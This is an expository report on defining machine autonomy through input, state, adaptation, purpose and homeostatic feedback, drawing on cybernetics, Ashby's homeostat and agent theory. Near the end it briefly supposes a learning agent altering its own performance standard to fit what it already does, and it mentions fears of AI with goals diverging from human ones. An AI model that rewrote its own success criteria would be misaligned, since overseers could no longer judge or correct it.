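# Adaptation and homeostatic feedback as a definition of machine autonomy

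## The definition and the terms it uses

Machine autonomy is the capacity of a machine to govern some part of its own behaviour. The word joins the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), and people now apply it to robots, vehicles, weapons and computer programs in different senses. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) saw no commonly accepted definition in artificial life or the cognitive sciences. Governments also differ in how they define autonomous weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) collected twelve official definitions in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The American definition covers existing weapons, while the French one describes systems that "do not currently exist".

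Under one proposed definition, the adaptive definition, a machine is autonomous when it takes inputs, updates its internal state, adjusts its outputs to serve its purposes better, and has homeostatic feedback that keeps it to those purposes. This definition combines ideas from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines that took shape in the 1940s, and agent theory, the part of computer science that deals with programs and robots acting on their own. The wording used here does not come from a canonical text.

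The closest published definition is the one Taddeo and Blanchard wrote for weapons. Apart from the parts about force and targets, it describes an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to achieve a goal in a changing environment, without the direct intervention of another agent. Such an agent "may also" be able to change its own transition rules, which determine its next state from its present state and input. Unlike the adaptive definition, Taddeo and Blanchard's makes adaptation optional and has no homeostatic clause. *Challenges for artificial cognitive systems* (2025) includes something close to a homeostatic clause. It ties autonomy to a basic regulatory system that sets a system's needs and "homeostatic goals" and uses internal sensory feedback to keep its vital parameters in range.

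### The five clauses

Taken apart, the definition has five clauses:

1. Input: events outside the machine affect it.
2. State update: the machine carries something from one moment to the next, and its inputs change what it carries.
3. Output adjustment: what the machine does changes in a way that serves its purpose better.
4. Purpose: there is some result that the machine's behaviour tends towards.
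5. Homeostatic feedback: when the machine drifts from that result, the drift itself brings about a correction.

The input clause excludes little more than machines that run through a set pattern whatever happens around them. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, called such machines "blind, deaf and dumb" in a passage that the Open University quotes in its teaching material. Goodrich's example is a toaster that heats every kind of bread for the same time and burns some of it. A toaster that sensed how brown the bread was would have an input. A landmine also has one, because it goes off when someone steps on it, yet Taddeo and Blanchard use it as their example of an agent that is merely automatic.

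Internal state is anything a system retains from one moment to the next that affects what it does. A lift that records which buttons people have pressed has internal state, and so does a vacuum cleaner that keeps a map of the rooms it has covered.

Output adjustment is harder to define because "better" can be read in two ways. On the weaker reading, any thermostat qualifies, because it varies its output as the room cools and each variation helps. On the stronger reading, the machine has to improve on its own earlier way of responding, so that it responds more usefully when it meets the same situation again. Only the stronger reading makes the definition distinctive. In this report, adaptation means a lasting change in how a system responds that makes it serve its purpose better.

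The definition leaves open where a system's purpose comes from. Taddeo and Blanchard criticise a similar gap in NATO's definition of an autonomous system, which refers to "desired goals" without specifying whether they belong to the system or to the organisation that deploys it. Castelfranchi and Falcone, agent theorists whom they quote, say that an agent's behaviour tends towards certain results because of internal constraints or representations, which design, evolution or learning may have produced. *Challenges for artificial cognitive systems* is stricter and requires the system to have its own goals and a sense of value "for the system". A heater with a dial on the wall meets Castelfranchi and Falcone's condition but not this stricter one. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, points out that public unease about autonomous AI centres on a system of the stricter kind, an artificial superintelligence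 whose self-generated goals diverge from human ones.

### Notation

A few symbols make the differences exact. Let x be a system's input, y its output and s its internal state. A reactive system is one whose present output depends only on its present input:

y = g(x)

Here g is a fixed rule, so it returns the same output whenever it gets the same input, whatever has happened in between. Reactive behaviour can still look complicated. In *Autonomy and Artificiality*, Boden (1993) recalls Herbert Simon's description of an ant taking an erratic path to food or to the nest. Simon explained the path as a series of simple reactions to obstacles, so its complexity comes from the terrain.

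A system with state needs two rules. The transition rule f fixes the next state, written s′, and g now takes the state into account:

s′ = f(s, x)

y = g(s, x)

The same input can now lead to different outputs, since s depends on what came before. Boden makes nearly the same distinction between a response determined only by the present state of the world and one mediated by inner mechanisms that depend partly on the creature's history. She treats the difference as a matter of degree.

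In an adaptive system f or g itself changes. One way to write this is to give the rules an adjustable number p, so that the output is y = g(s, x; p), and to add a further rule that revises p when things go badly. The change has to be an improvement, or it is only a change. (A critic may reply that p, being something the system carries forward, is just more state. Taddeo and Blanchard themselves count the weights of a neural network, which an engineer would usually call its parameters, as part of its internal state.)

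In mathematics, the term "autonomous system" has an unrelated meaning. It refers to a set of differential equations in which time does not appear explicitly, written dx/dt = F(x) rather than dx/dt = F(x, t), where x now stands for the state of the system. An autonomous equation describes a cup of coffee cooling in a room at constant temperature. If someone carries the cup outdoors, where the air temperature depends on the time of day, the equation is no longer autonomous, although the cup's degree of self-government has not changed. The mathematical property is neither necessary nor sufficient for any of the five clauses.

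### Feedback and homeostasis

In a feedback loop, the effect of a device's action influences what the device does next. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, explains this with a toilet tank. After a flush, the water level falls, and a float falls with it and opens a valve. Water flows in and raises the float, which closes the valve. The causation is circular because the float and the water level affect each other.

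This is negative feedback, in which a deviation from a target, called the set point, causes action that reduces the deviation. In the toilet tank, the set point is a water level, which the owner can change by moving the float along the link that joins it to the valve. In positive feedback, a deviation causes action that enlarges it. This is why a microphone howls when it is too close to its loudspeaker, and a tank with positive feedback would let in more water when it was already too full. Since positive feedback alone drives a device to extremes, the chapter concludes that all feedback control must ultimately rest on negative feedback.

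Psychologists who borrowed the idea divided the feedback loop into parts. *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (2017) lists four: a monitor for the current state, a monitor for the ideal state, a comparator that evaluates the difference, and an output that reduces it. It adds that the agent must have "some idea" of which actions will shrink the gap. Without that, a loop could measure the error perfectly and still act in the wrong direction.

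Such loops achieve homeostasis in living bodies. Homeostasis means keeping chosen internal variables within bounds while outside conditions change. According to *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013), the nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard was probably the first to recognise that an organism must keep its internal environment nearly constant to live. The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word from the Greek for "similar" and "standing still". "Standing still" is a little misleading, because a body constantly works to hold its temperature by sweating, shivering and burning fuel faster or slower.

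In the last clause of the definition, "feedback" refers to a mechanism that can act on anything the device can sense, inside or outside it. "Homeostatic" adds that the regulated variable must belong to the system, so whether a device satisfies the clause depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

### A room heater

A hypothetical room with a heat pump shows how much these ideas differ. The room cools by 0.1 degrees per hour for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. The pump can warm or cool the room, depending on the setting of a valve in the pump. The target is 20 degrees. T is the room temperature and A is the outside temperature.

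Without feedback, the pump adds a constant 1.6 degrees per hour, and the room settles 16 degrees above the outside temperature. The room is therefore at 16 degrees when it is 0 outside and at 26 when it is 10 outside, so it warms by as much as the weather does.

Now let the controller read the thermometer and supply 0.4 degrees per hour for each degree of shortfall, which is a reactive rule, y = 0.4(20 − T). The room temperature changes per hour by

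−0.1(T − A) + 0.4(20 − T)

This comes to zero when T = 16 + 0.2A, so the room settles at 16 degrees when it is 0 outside and at 18 when it is 10 outside. Feedback has reduced a ten-degree swing outside to a two-degree swing inside, but the room doesn't reach 20 in either case. The controller supplies heat in proportion to the shortfall, so it supplies none when there is no shortfall. At 16 degrees, the shortfall of 4 yields 1.6 degrees per hour, which matches what the room is losing. With a response ten times stronger (4 instead of 0.4), the room would still be about half a degree short on the colder day.

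Adding internal state removes the error. The controller keeps a running total s of past shortfalls, which grows by 20 − T per hour, and adds 0.05s to its output. Because s stops changing only when T is exactly 20, the room can settle only at that temperature, and with these numbers it does. When it is 0 outside, s settles at 40, which supplies the 2 degrees per hour that a room at 20 loses. When it is 10 outside, s settles at 20. The value of s therefore reflects how cold the weather has been, although the controller has no outdoor thermometer. A room that starts at 16 degrees with s at zero takes more than eighteen hours to come within half a degree of the target. Throughout, f and g stay the same, so on the stronger reading nothing has adapted.

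Suppose that an installer fits the valve backwards, so that the pump cools when the controller calls for heat. The reactive controller now drives the room away from its target. At 16 degrees inside and 0 outside, the room loses 3.2 degrees per hour, and the colder it gets, the harder the pump cools it. In the equation the cooling increases without limit, though a real pump could not go beyond full power. The running total makes matters worse, because the shortfalls accumulate and each one now adds to the cooling. In the long run, the deviation grows by a factor of about 1.5 each hour with the total, compared with 1.35 without it.

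The room recovers if the controller can change its own rule. Let the output be y = 0.4p(20 − T), where p starts at +1, and let the controller flip the sign of p when T leaves the range from 15 to 25 degrees. With the valve newly reversed and the room at 16, T falls to 15 in about eighteen minutes. Then p becomes −1, the two reversals cancel, and the room returns to its old resting value of 16. It does not reach 20 because the flip corrects the direction of the response but not the old shortfall. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby called systems that change themselves in this way ultrastable. In the 1940s he built a machine, the homeostat, which made stepwise changes to its own structure until a critical variable came back within limits, as Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* describes.

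| Controller | Rest at 0 outside | Rest at 10 outside | Valve reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant heat, no feedback | 16 | 26 | Settles at −16 and −6 |
| Feedback only | 16 | 18 | Runs away |
| Feedback and running total | 20 | 20 | Runs away faster |
| Feedback and sign rule | 16 | 18 | Returns to 16 and 18 |
| Feedback, running total and sign rule | 20 | 20 | Returns to 20 |

Feedback, state and adaptation are distinct, and each solves a different problem. Feedback reduces the effect of the weather. State, here the running total, removes the error that remains. Adaptation, here the sign rule, handles a fault that the designer did not anticipate. A machine can also have state without feedback. A central-heating timer, for example, keeps track of the time of day but does not respond to the temperature.

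The sign rule can make control worse in very cold weather. If it is −10 degrees outside and the valve is fitted correctly, the room would settle at 14 degrees if the sign stayed the same. But the sign flips when T falls past 15, and the controller begins to cool a house that is already cold. This changes the control rule for the worse, so it does not count as adaptation under the definition above. Whether a mechanism is adaptive therefore depends partly on the conditions it meets.

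The controller in the last row of the table comes close to meeting all five clauses. It has an input, a state, a response that it can correct, and a target. Whether its feedback is homeostatic depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Room temperature is external if the system is only the controller, but internal if the system is the whole heated house, which keeps the temperature steady against the weather. The definition makes the house autonomous if the second boundary is used and the householder's choice of purpose is accepted as the system's purpose.

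Some will conclude from this that the definition requires too little, and others will accept the result. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), which proposes building homeostatic variables into AI systems, describes the same disagreement about its own design. On a strict biological view, such regulation is an engineering analogue of autonomy, while on a functionalist view it may be a specification of the mechanism.

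### Five views of the definition

The cybernetic view, which goes back to a 1943 paper by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, explains purposeful behaviour in both people and machines by negative feedback. In the computing view, autonomy depends on whether an agent's behaviour comes from its own state and experience or from someone else's intervention. The biological view ties autonomy to self-maintenance. For example, Barandiaran's *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* (2003) defines it in terms of the homeostatic maintenance of "essential variables", which must stay within limits for the system to survive. The operator-centred view judges autonomy by how much a machine can do without people. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) defines it this way, as achieving a given goal independently of human input, within rules that constrain the system's behaviour.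 The reflective view reserves the word for agents that can examine or set their own principles. The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) takes this standard from Immanuel Kant to consider whether machines have autonomy or only independence.

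## The cybernetic view that feedback makes a machine purposeful

The cybernetic account of purpose grew out of work on anti-aircraft gunnery during the Second World War. Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a present state and an intended one. In gunnery, the gap is the distance between the target and the bursting shells. Engineers had long used negative feedback in steam-engine governors and thermostats. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth applied the same analysis to animals and people.

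### A classification of behaviour

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, study an object only through its outputs and how these relate to its inputs. By behaviour they mean any change of the object with respect to its surroundings. They deliberately leave out internal structure, which lets them describe a torpedo and a cat in the same terms. They then divide behaviour into two classes, divide one of those in two, and continue in this way for four divisions in all.

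"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first divides behaviour into active and passive according to the source of its energy. Behaviour is active when the object itself supplies the energy for what it does, including energy it stored earlier. A thrown stone behaves passively, and so does a soaring bird, which controls energy that stays in the air around it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues divide active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. They admit that this definition is vague, but defend it by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses a purpose, not a sequence of muscle contractions. They consider this purpose a physiological fact, and suggest that it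 explains why physiologists could not reproduce a voluntary act by stimulating the motor regions of the brain, since the stimulus triggers the output pathways without triggering a purpose.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" rejects the common opinion that all machines are purposeful. Roulette wheels are designed to be purposeless. A clock is useful and orderly, but its movement does not tend towards any final condition. A gun can serve a definite purpose, but hitting something is not part of how it works, and it works equally well when someone fires it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is different because its course depends on where the target is. These examples distinguish the purpose people have for a machine from a purpose towards which the machine's own operation is directed. The adaptive definition needs this distinction because almost every machine serves somebody's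 purpose, so without it the purpose clause would exclude very little.

Rosenblueth and colleagues further divide purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal correct it along the way. They call behaviour with such feedback teleological. A snake striking at a frog has no such feedback, because the strike is over before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. A machine set to hit a luminous object, but insensitive to light, belongs to the same class as the snake's strike.

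That last example is hard to reconcile with what Rosenblueth and colleagues say about guns. A person who aims a gun at a lamp has also set a machine to hit a luminous object that the machine cannot detect, and it is hard to see why only one of these machines is purposeful. The difficulty disappears if purpose always requires feedback. They come close to this when they write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, with signals from the goal "at some time". The snake meets this requirement because it sees the frog before it strikes, but the machine that cannot detect light does not.

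Feedback can also make a machine's errors grow. A machine that steers towards a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger correction, overshoot further the other way and finally miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. Such a patient's hand is steady at rest but swings more and more widely as it carries a glass of water to the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The comparison between machine and patient supports their case better than their definitions do, because it uses an engineering fault to suggest a hypothesis about a disease.

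The final division concerns prediction. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. The cat's prediction is first-order because it anticipates only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, since the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target, and shooting with a bow requires a higher order still. An animal's senses also limit what it can predict. A bloodhound following a trail does not predict, because smell gives it only spatial information.

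The torpedo responds to the target's present position, so its purposeful behavior doesn't require a cause that comes later than its effect, the idea that had discredited teleology. The torpedo can be as deterministic as a clock.

The adaptive definition takes the concepts of input, output, purpose and negative feedback from the classification. The classification has no category for a machine that improves how it responds. Its authors expected any robot that engineers could build at the time to have "quite rudimentary" learning and memory.

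### Taylor's objection and the reply

The American philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objects that these definitions are far too broad. If behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, he points out, then a still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. He adds that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation", which he takes to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship.

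If that is all a goal means, anything that moves under its own power can be interpreted as having one, because it eventually stops, and always near something. Suppose a wind-up clock runs down and stops just as a church bell strikes noon. Its spring supplied the energy, so its behaviour was active, and it ended in a definite relation in time to another event. Read literally, the definition allows us to interpret stopping at noon as the clock's goal, even though the paper uses a clock as its example of a machine without one.

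Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied to Taylor in October of the same year, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. Taylor had attacked their criteria of purpose, their definition of behaviour, their use of "correlation" and their claim that a system may reach a final condition. They remark, with some irritation, that he seems to object to nearly everything in their paper. Their best-known example, which opens *The Engineering of Purpose*, is a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it makes to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human or a set of mechanical sense organs and controls is guiding it.

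The example is a good answer to anyone who would infer a purpose from the behaviour of the car with a driver. If the car swerves left when the man dodges left, and right when he dodges right, an observer has the same evidence of purpose whether or not it has a driver. The example also suggests a test, which is to move the goal and see whether the object changes course. The clock fails this test because it runs on unchanged if someone rings the bell an hour early. Appealing to negative feedback therefore answers much of Taylor's objection. But this answer depends entirely on feedback, so the objection applies as strongly as before to the 1943 category of purpose without feedback.

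The test also leaves some doubt about what the goal is. A car that follows the man also follows his hat, so an observer can't tell which one is the goal until the wind blows the hat off. More tests would narrow the possibilities, but an observer could always describe the remaining goal in more than one way.

The reply is weaker on the question of what purpose is. The two cars look alike from the road, but the driver intends to hit the man, and the 1943 paper itself bases the concept of purpose on people's awareness of their voluntary activity. A method that leaves out internal structure cannot show that the mechanical car has any such intention or awareness, only that the behaviour does not reveal the difference. In a rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had removed some difficulties but thought that fundamental questions remained. He also accepted as fair the complaint that he had offered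 no conception of purpose of his own. A note published in the same journal the next year under the same title, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1951), suggested that the discussion had overlooked the psychological side of the problem.

The narrower claim that survives is that control by negative feedback is a real and testable kind of goal-directedness, shared by animals and machines, including thermostats and toilet tanks. Anyone who wants autonomy to mean more than this needs a further condition, such as the one supplied by the psychiatrist Ashby.

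### Ultrastability

Negative feedback works only if its connections run the right way, as the room heater with the backwards valve showed. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) notes that a thermostat whose parts were assembled at random would have an even chance of being stable. He asks what sort of thermostat could rearrange its own parts until it was stable.

Ashby was interested in animals. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may paw at it, stalk it, walk into it or sit too far away and stay cold. An experienced cat sits at a comfortable distance, moves back when the fire burns up and comes closer when it burns low. Ashby assumes that the nervous system is a mechanism and asks what kind of mechanism could change in this way, and why the change should usually be for the better.

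"Better" needs a definition that doesn't depend on what an experimenter thinks the animal ought to do. Ashby calls behaviour adaptive if it keeps the animal's essential variables within physiological limits. One such variable is the blood's glucose concentration. Below about 0.06 per cent the tissues starve, and levels above about 0.18 per cent have other ill effects. When the level falls, the liver releases glucose and the animal's appetite grows. When it rises too far, insulin makes the liver remove glucose from the blood. For the kitten, the variable is skin temperature. Ashby sees no difference in principle between sweating and moving away from a fire, because both keep an essential variable within its limits. He uses "adaptive" for the cat's settled behaviour, but he set out to explain the lasting change from kitten to cat, which is adaptation on the stronger reading of the adaptive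 definition.

*A framework for adaptive behaviour* (Di Paolo, 2006) clearly separates the two feedback loops in Ashby's mechanism. The fast loop runs through the environment. The cat moves, the heat on its skin changes, and the cat moves again. Parameters in the nervous system determine which movement follows each sensation. As long as these parameters stay the same, the cat responds in the same way. Ashby calls the whole pattern of behaviour under one set of parameters a field.

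The slow loop runs from the essential variables to those parameters, which behave as step-functions, holding one value for a while and then jumping to another. A fuse, for example, has a low resistance until the current reaches a certain strength, and then a very high one. The condition that makes a step-function jump is its critical state. In an animal, the critical states surround the normal range of the essential variables.

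Suppose the animal starts with an unstable field. The variables move outwards until they reach a critical state, and a parameter jumps. The variables then follow a new field from their current values. If this field is also unstable, they reach another critical state and a parameter jumps again. Under a stable field, they return to the normal range, which has no critical states, so the parameters stop changing. The heater's sign rule worked in the same way, with a single parameter. An ultrastable system has no mechanism for comparing fields or predicting their effects. A stable field lasts because only unstable fields lead to parameter changes, and Ashby likens the process to natural selection.

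The closest match Ashby found in nature was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that the biologist Jennings had studied. When a cloud of carmine grains drifts over it, *Stentor* at first carries on as normal. Then it bends to one side, briefly reverses the water current that its hairs produce, and contracts into its tube. If the grains are still there when it comes out, it contracts again at once, without repeating the earlier steps. Eventually it breaks loose and swims away. Because the same stimulus produces different responses at different times, Ashby infers that something inside the animal has jumped to a new value and stayed there, although he concedes that direct evidence of such step-functions in living organisms was "almost entirely lacking".

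Di Paolo questions the idea of an essential variable, because a variable that can go out of bounds without killing the animal does not seem essential. Ashby's answer is to place the critical states inside the lethal limits, so that the parameters change before the variable reaches those limits. This makes the mechanism work, but it means that a warning sign triggers the change rather than the danger itself, and an animal can meet one without the other. Ashby notes that animals spit out strychnine because it is intensely bitter but are defenceless against a tasteless poison. He also cites a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain, whose mother had several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against a hot stove.

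### The homeostat

Ashby built the homeostat in 1948 to test this reasoning. Each of its four units carries a pivoted magnet whose angle from the central position is the variable to keep within limits. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water between two electrodes and picks up a voltage that depends on the angle. The unit converts this voltage into a current roughly proportional to the magnet's deviation and sends it to the other three units, where it passes through coils that push their magnets. Each unit also acts on itself, so there are sixteen effects. Each effect has one control for its direction and another for its strength, making thirty-two settings. With some settings, the magnets move to the centre and resist being moved away, while with others they swing away from the centre faster and faster.

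For the slow loop, Ashby gave each unit a stepping switch, or uniselector, with 25 positions. Each position connects different components, whose values he took from a published table of random numbers. The four switches together allow 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. A switch begins to step when its magnet has swung about 45 degrees from the centre, and it steps every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back. The delay is necessary because a faster switch could leave a good setting before the magnet had time to return.

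In the simplest test, a single unit fed its output back into itself. When Ashby pushed the magnet, it returned to the centre. He then reversed the connection between output and input, and the magnet moved away from the centre until the switch stepped. The first new setting happened to be stable. He reversed the connection a second time, and three settings failed before the fourth brought the magnet back.

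With two units, Ashby controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand and left the effect of unit 2 on unit 1 to a stepping switch. At first, an upward movement of magnet 2 pushed magnet 1 upwards. After Ashby reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 and the switch moved one step, the same movement pushed magnet 1 downwards. The machine had compensated for his reversal by reversing the other effect. Three units in a ring gave the same result.

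Ashby compares this with an automatic pilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round. Wired this way, an ordinary autopilot would increase any roll until the aircraft turned over. A homeostat in its place would step through its switch settings as the roll grew, until one levelled the aircraft.

In the most telling test, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together. This made the machine unstable, and the switches stepped until it was stable again. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable once more. The new setting had therefore depended on the fibre, which he had thought of only after the machine was finished.

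He also trained the machine to move magnet 2 the opposite way when he moved magnet 1. Whenever magnet 2 moved the same way, he "punished" the machine by forcing magnet 3 to an extreme position, which made the switches step. After two punishments magnet 2 moved as he wanted, and it continued to do so in later tests. In another experiment he reversed one connection from time to time, which gave the machine two alternating environments. It kept changing until it reached a setting that was stable in both.

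The homeostat meets every clause of the adaptive definition, including the stronger reading of the clause on output adjustment, because its new way of responding persists. The evidence consists of single tracings, some of which Ashby calls typical. They show that such recoveries happen but give little indication of how often the machine failed. The faults were also ones that some available setting could correct. Ashby's later law of requisite variety and the good regulator theorem address what regulators in general need in order to cope.

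Ashby acknowledges the machine's weaknesses. It cannot get gradually better, as a puppy does at standing, because a setting either holds or fails. If it adapts to one environment, then to another, and then returns to the first, it usually has to start over, whereas a child who learns two times three does not forget two times two. It also has no defence against a sudden danger. If passing through a particular state released a spring that dragged the magnets away, the machine would do nothing to avoid that state, because no earlier state would indicate the danger. Ashby notes that hunters and trappers exploit the same weakness in animals.

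### Why blind trial takes too long

A more serious problem is how long the machine could take to find a stable setting. Suppose that any setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in a given environment, and that the machine needs one second on average to find a stable one. Finding a single setting that is stable in three environments would then take about a minute and a half, and finding one that is stable in twenty would take 3.2 billion centuries.

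The same thing happens when the number of variables grows. Let q be the chance that a variable becomes stable in any one second, and let there be n variables. Ashby compares three arrangements, with q equal to one half and n equal to 1,000:

| How the variables become stable | Average wait | With q = ½ and n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | 1/qⁿ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
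| One after another, each staying stable | n/q | About 33 minutes |
| Independently, each staying stable | Of the order of 1/q | A few seconds |

Ashby's formulas give 2,000 seconds for the sequential case and 2 seconds for the independent one, but the book gives about eight minutes and about half a second. Ashby says the formula for the independent case is only a rough guide, and the slowest of a thousand variables would take about eleven seconds on average. These corrections hardly matter compared with the figure in the first row of the table.

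Ashby imagines a person watching the final digits of passing number plates and hoping to see 0 to 9 in order. This would take about ten billion cars if the digits had to appear on ten cars in a row, but only about a hundred (Ashby says fifty) if other cars could come in between. Crystals can form for the same reason. A molecule that happens to arrive in the right position joins the crystal and stays there, whatever the other molecules are doing.

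A homeostat with as many parts as a brain would take practically forever to find one setting that suited all of them at once, yet human infants adapt within about twenty years. Ashby concludes that a large adaptive system must consist of parts that can find their own stable settings and keep them while the others are still searching. Unlike the homeostat, such a system can also be partly adapted, and it can gain a new adaptation without losing an old one. He cites an experiment in which a sea anemone learned to reject filter paper soaked in meat juice on one side of its mouth, and then had to learn this again on the other side.

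The subsystems cannot be completely separate, however, because an animal's activities affect one another. A learner driver changing gear may accidentally steer towards the pavement, and has to learn to keep the two actions apart while still using both to drive. Ashby's solution is to make the subsystems independent only some of the time, using variables that are sometimes constant. A variable transmits no changes while it is constant, so a group of constant variables isolates the subsystems on either side of it from each other. When the variables start to vary, they reconnect the subsystems. Di Paolo calls a system made up of ultrastable subsystems multistable.

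Solving a problem part by part works only to the extent that the parts are independent. Ashby ranks environments by difficulty, from easy ones with a few independent variables to hard ones with many richly connected variables. The homeostat is also slow partly because it uses so little information. Its switch responds only to whether the magnet has passed the limit, so a setting that nearly worked is discarded just like one that failed badly, and the next setting has no special relation to the last.

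### Who set the homeostat's purpose

Ashby chose the 45-degree threshold and the central position to which the homeostat's magnets return, but not the setting at which the machine came to rest. He had filled the switches with random values, and in the test with the glass fibre he had not foreseen the problem, let alone the solution.

He also shows how easily someone else could change the machine's goal by altering what it senses. Suppose an ultrastable machine with limits at 0 and 10 senses an outside quantity a, such as temperature, through a device that reports 5a − 20. The machine will change its settings until it holds a between 4 and 6. If someone alters the device to report 5a + 5, the same machine will hold a between −1 and 1. Similarly, a machine that moves toward bright places will go to red places if its sensor has a red filter, and to green ones if the filter is green. The machine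 has no means of detecting that its goal has been changed.

*The Engineering of Purpose* leads into a chapter of *The Things We Do* that starts from a gap in cybernetics, which had not yet clearly explained how a feedback system represents its purpose or where that purpose comes from. This gap would have troubled Ashby less. Di Paolo describes Ashby's method as treating the organism as a purposeless machine, so that purposeful behaviour must be explained rather than assumed. Ashby observes that a pendulum reacts to every push with a force towards the centre, and that a medieval scientist would have said it "seeks the centre". He is willing to call any stable system goal-seeking in this sense.

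Ashby also has an answer to the complaint that the homeostat's limits came from outside, which is that the cat's did too. Natural selection fixed the range of skin temperature that a cat can tolerate, and Ashby lists the definition of essential variables among the six things that genes must specify for an animal to be ultrastable. If limits from outside disqualify the homeostat, they seem to disqualify the cat as well.

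The argument succeeds about where the limits come from, but the two cases differ in what happens when the system fails to stay within them. A cat that stays too close to the fire gets burned. If the homeostat's stepping switches jammed, its magnets would stay at the end of their travel, but this would not damage the machine. This difference is why the biological view requires that the limits be the system's own.

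## The computing view that an autonomous agent relies on its own state and experience

Ashby fixed the limits that the homeostat had to stay within, but the machine found a setting that kept it there. Computer scientists who study agents often treat this kind of discovery as a sign of autonomy. They ask how much of an agent's behaviour comes from what it has sensed and learned, and how much its designer specified in advance.

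### Reflex, memory and learning

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the best-known textbook in the field, defines an agent very broadly. *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, by Franklin and Graesser, quotes the definition from the 1995 edition, under which an agent is anything that can be regarded as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. Russell and Norvig then sort agents by what happens between sensing and acting. Their running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B.

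A simple reflex agent chooses its action using only its current sensor readings, which makes it a reactive system, y = g(x). For example, a reflex vacuum cleaner with two squares to clean sucks if its current square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. Once both squares are clean, it moves between them forever because it keeps no record of where it has been.

A model-based agent keeps an internal state that represents the parts of the world it cannot currently sense. It updates that state using a model of how the world changes by itself and how the agent's own actions affect it. A model-based cleaner can stop when its state records that B was clean a moment ago.

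A learning agent has four parts. One part chooses actions, and simpler agents have only this part. A critic compares the results with a performance standard. A learning element uses the critic's assessment to change the part that chooses actions, and a problem generator suggests actions that may turn out badly but will teach the agent something. A cleaner built like this could learn where dirt tends to appear and go there first.

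Russell and Norvig hold that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. They give the example of a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest, because evolution built in an assumption that the beetle cannot revise.

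By this measure, memory alone adds little autonomy. The model-based cleaner carries more internal state than the reflex cleaner, but its designer supplied the model, so it relies on the designer's knowledge at least as much. The same is true of the room heater with the running total, because an engineer chose the rule that turns the total into heat. The homeostat is more autonomous, since its random components held no information about which settings would work. In terms of the adaptive definition, autonomy here depends almost entirely on the stronger reading of the output-adjustment clause and hardly at all on the state-update clause.

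By this measure, autonomy is a matter of degree and can increase during an agent's life. Russell and Norvig think it reasonable to give a machine some initial knowledge, as evolution gives animals reflexes that keep them alive long enough to learn. With enough experience, the machine's behaviour may become effectively independent of that knowledge. A competent machine can still score low. A lift with perfect instructions has nothing to learn, so it scores lower than a clumsy robot that has worked out for itself how to open a door.

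Russell and Norvig place the performance standard outside the learning agent and insist that it be fixed, since an agent that could alter it might adjust it to fit whatever it was already doing. Their agent can therefore learn almost everything except what counts as doing well. Anyone who wants the purpose clause to require that the machine have its own purpose will find this too weak, but it does give a reason for not letting the machine change its purpose.

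### Telling an agent from a program

Franklin and Graesser complain that the textbook's definition of an agent is far too broad. If receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent. They reviewed about ten other definitions from the 1990s, looking for a narrower one.

Among these is a definition by the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, which has four conditions. Agents operate without the direct intervention of others and have "some kind of control over their actions and internal state". They communicate with other agents. They notice changes in their surroundings and respond in good time, which Wooldridge and Jennings call reactivity. And they take the initiative in pursuing goals, instead of only responding. (Reactivity here means promptness. It has nothing to do with the reactive systems of this report, which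 lack memory, and an agent can be prompt with or without one.)

The adaptive definition requires a machine to update its internal state, but not to have exclusive control over it. For example, a householder can change a heater controller's target by turning the dial.

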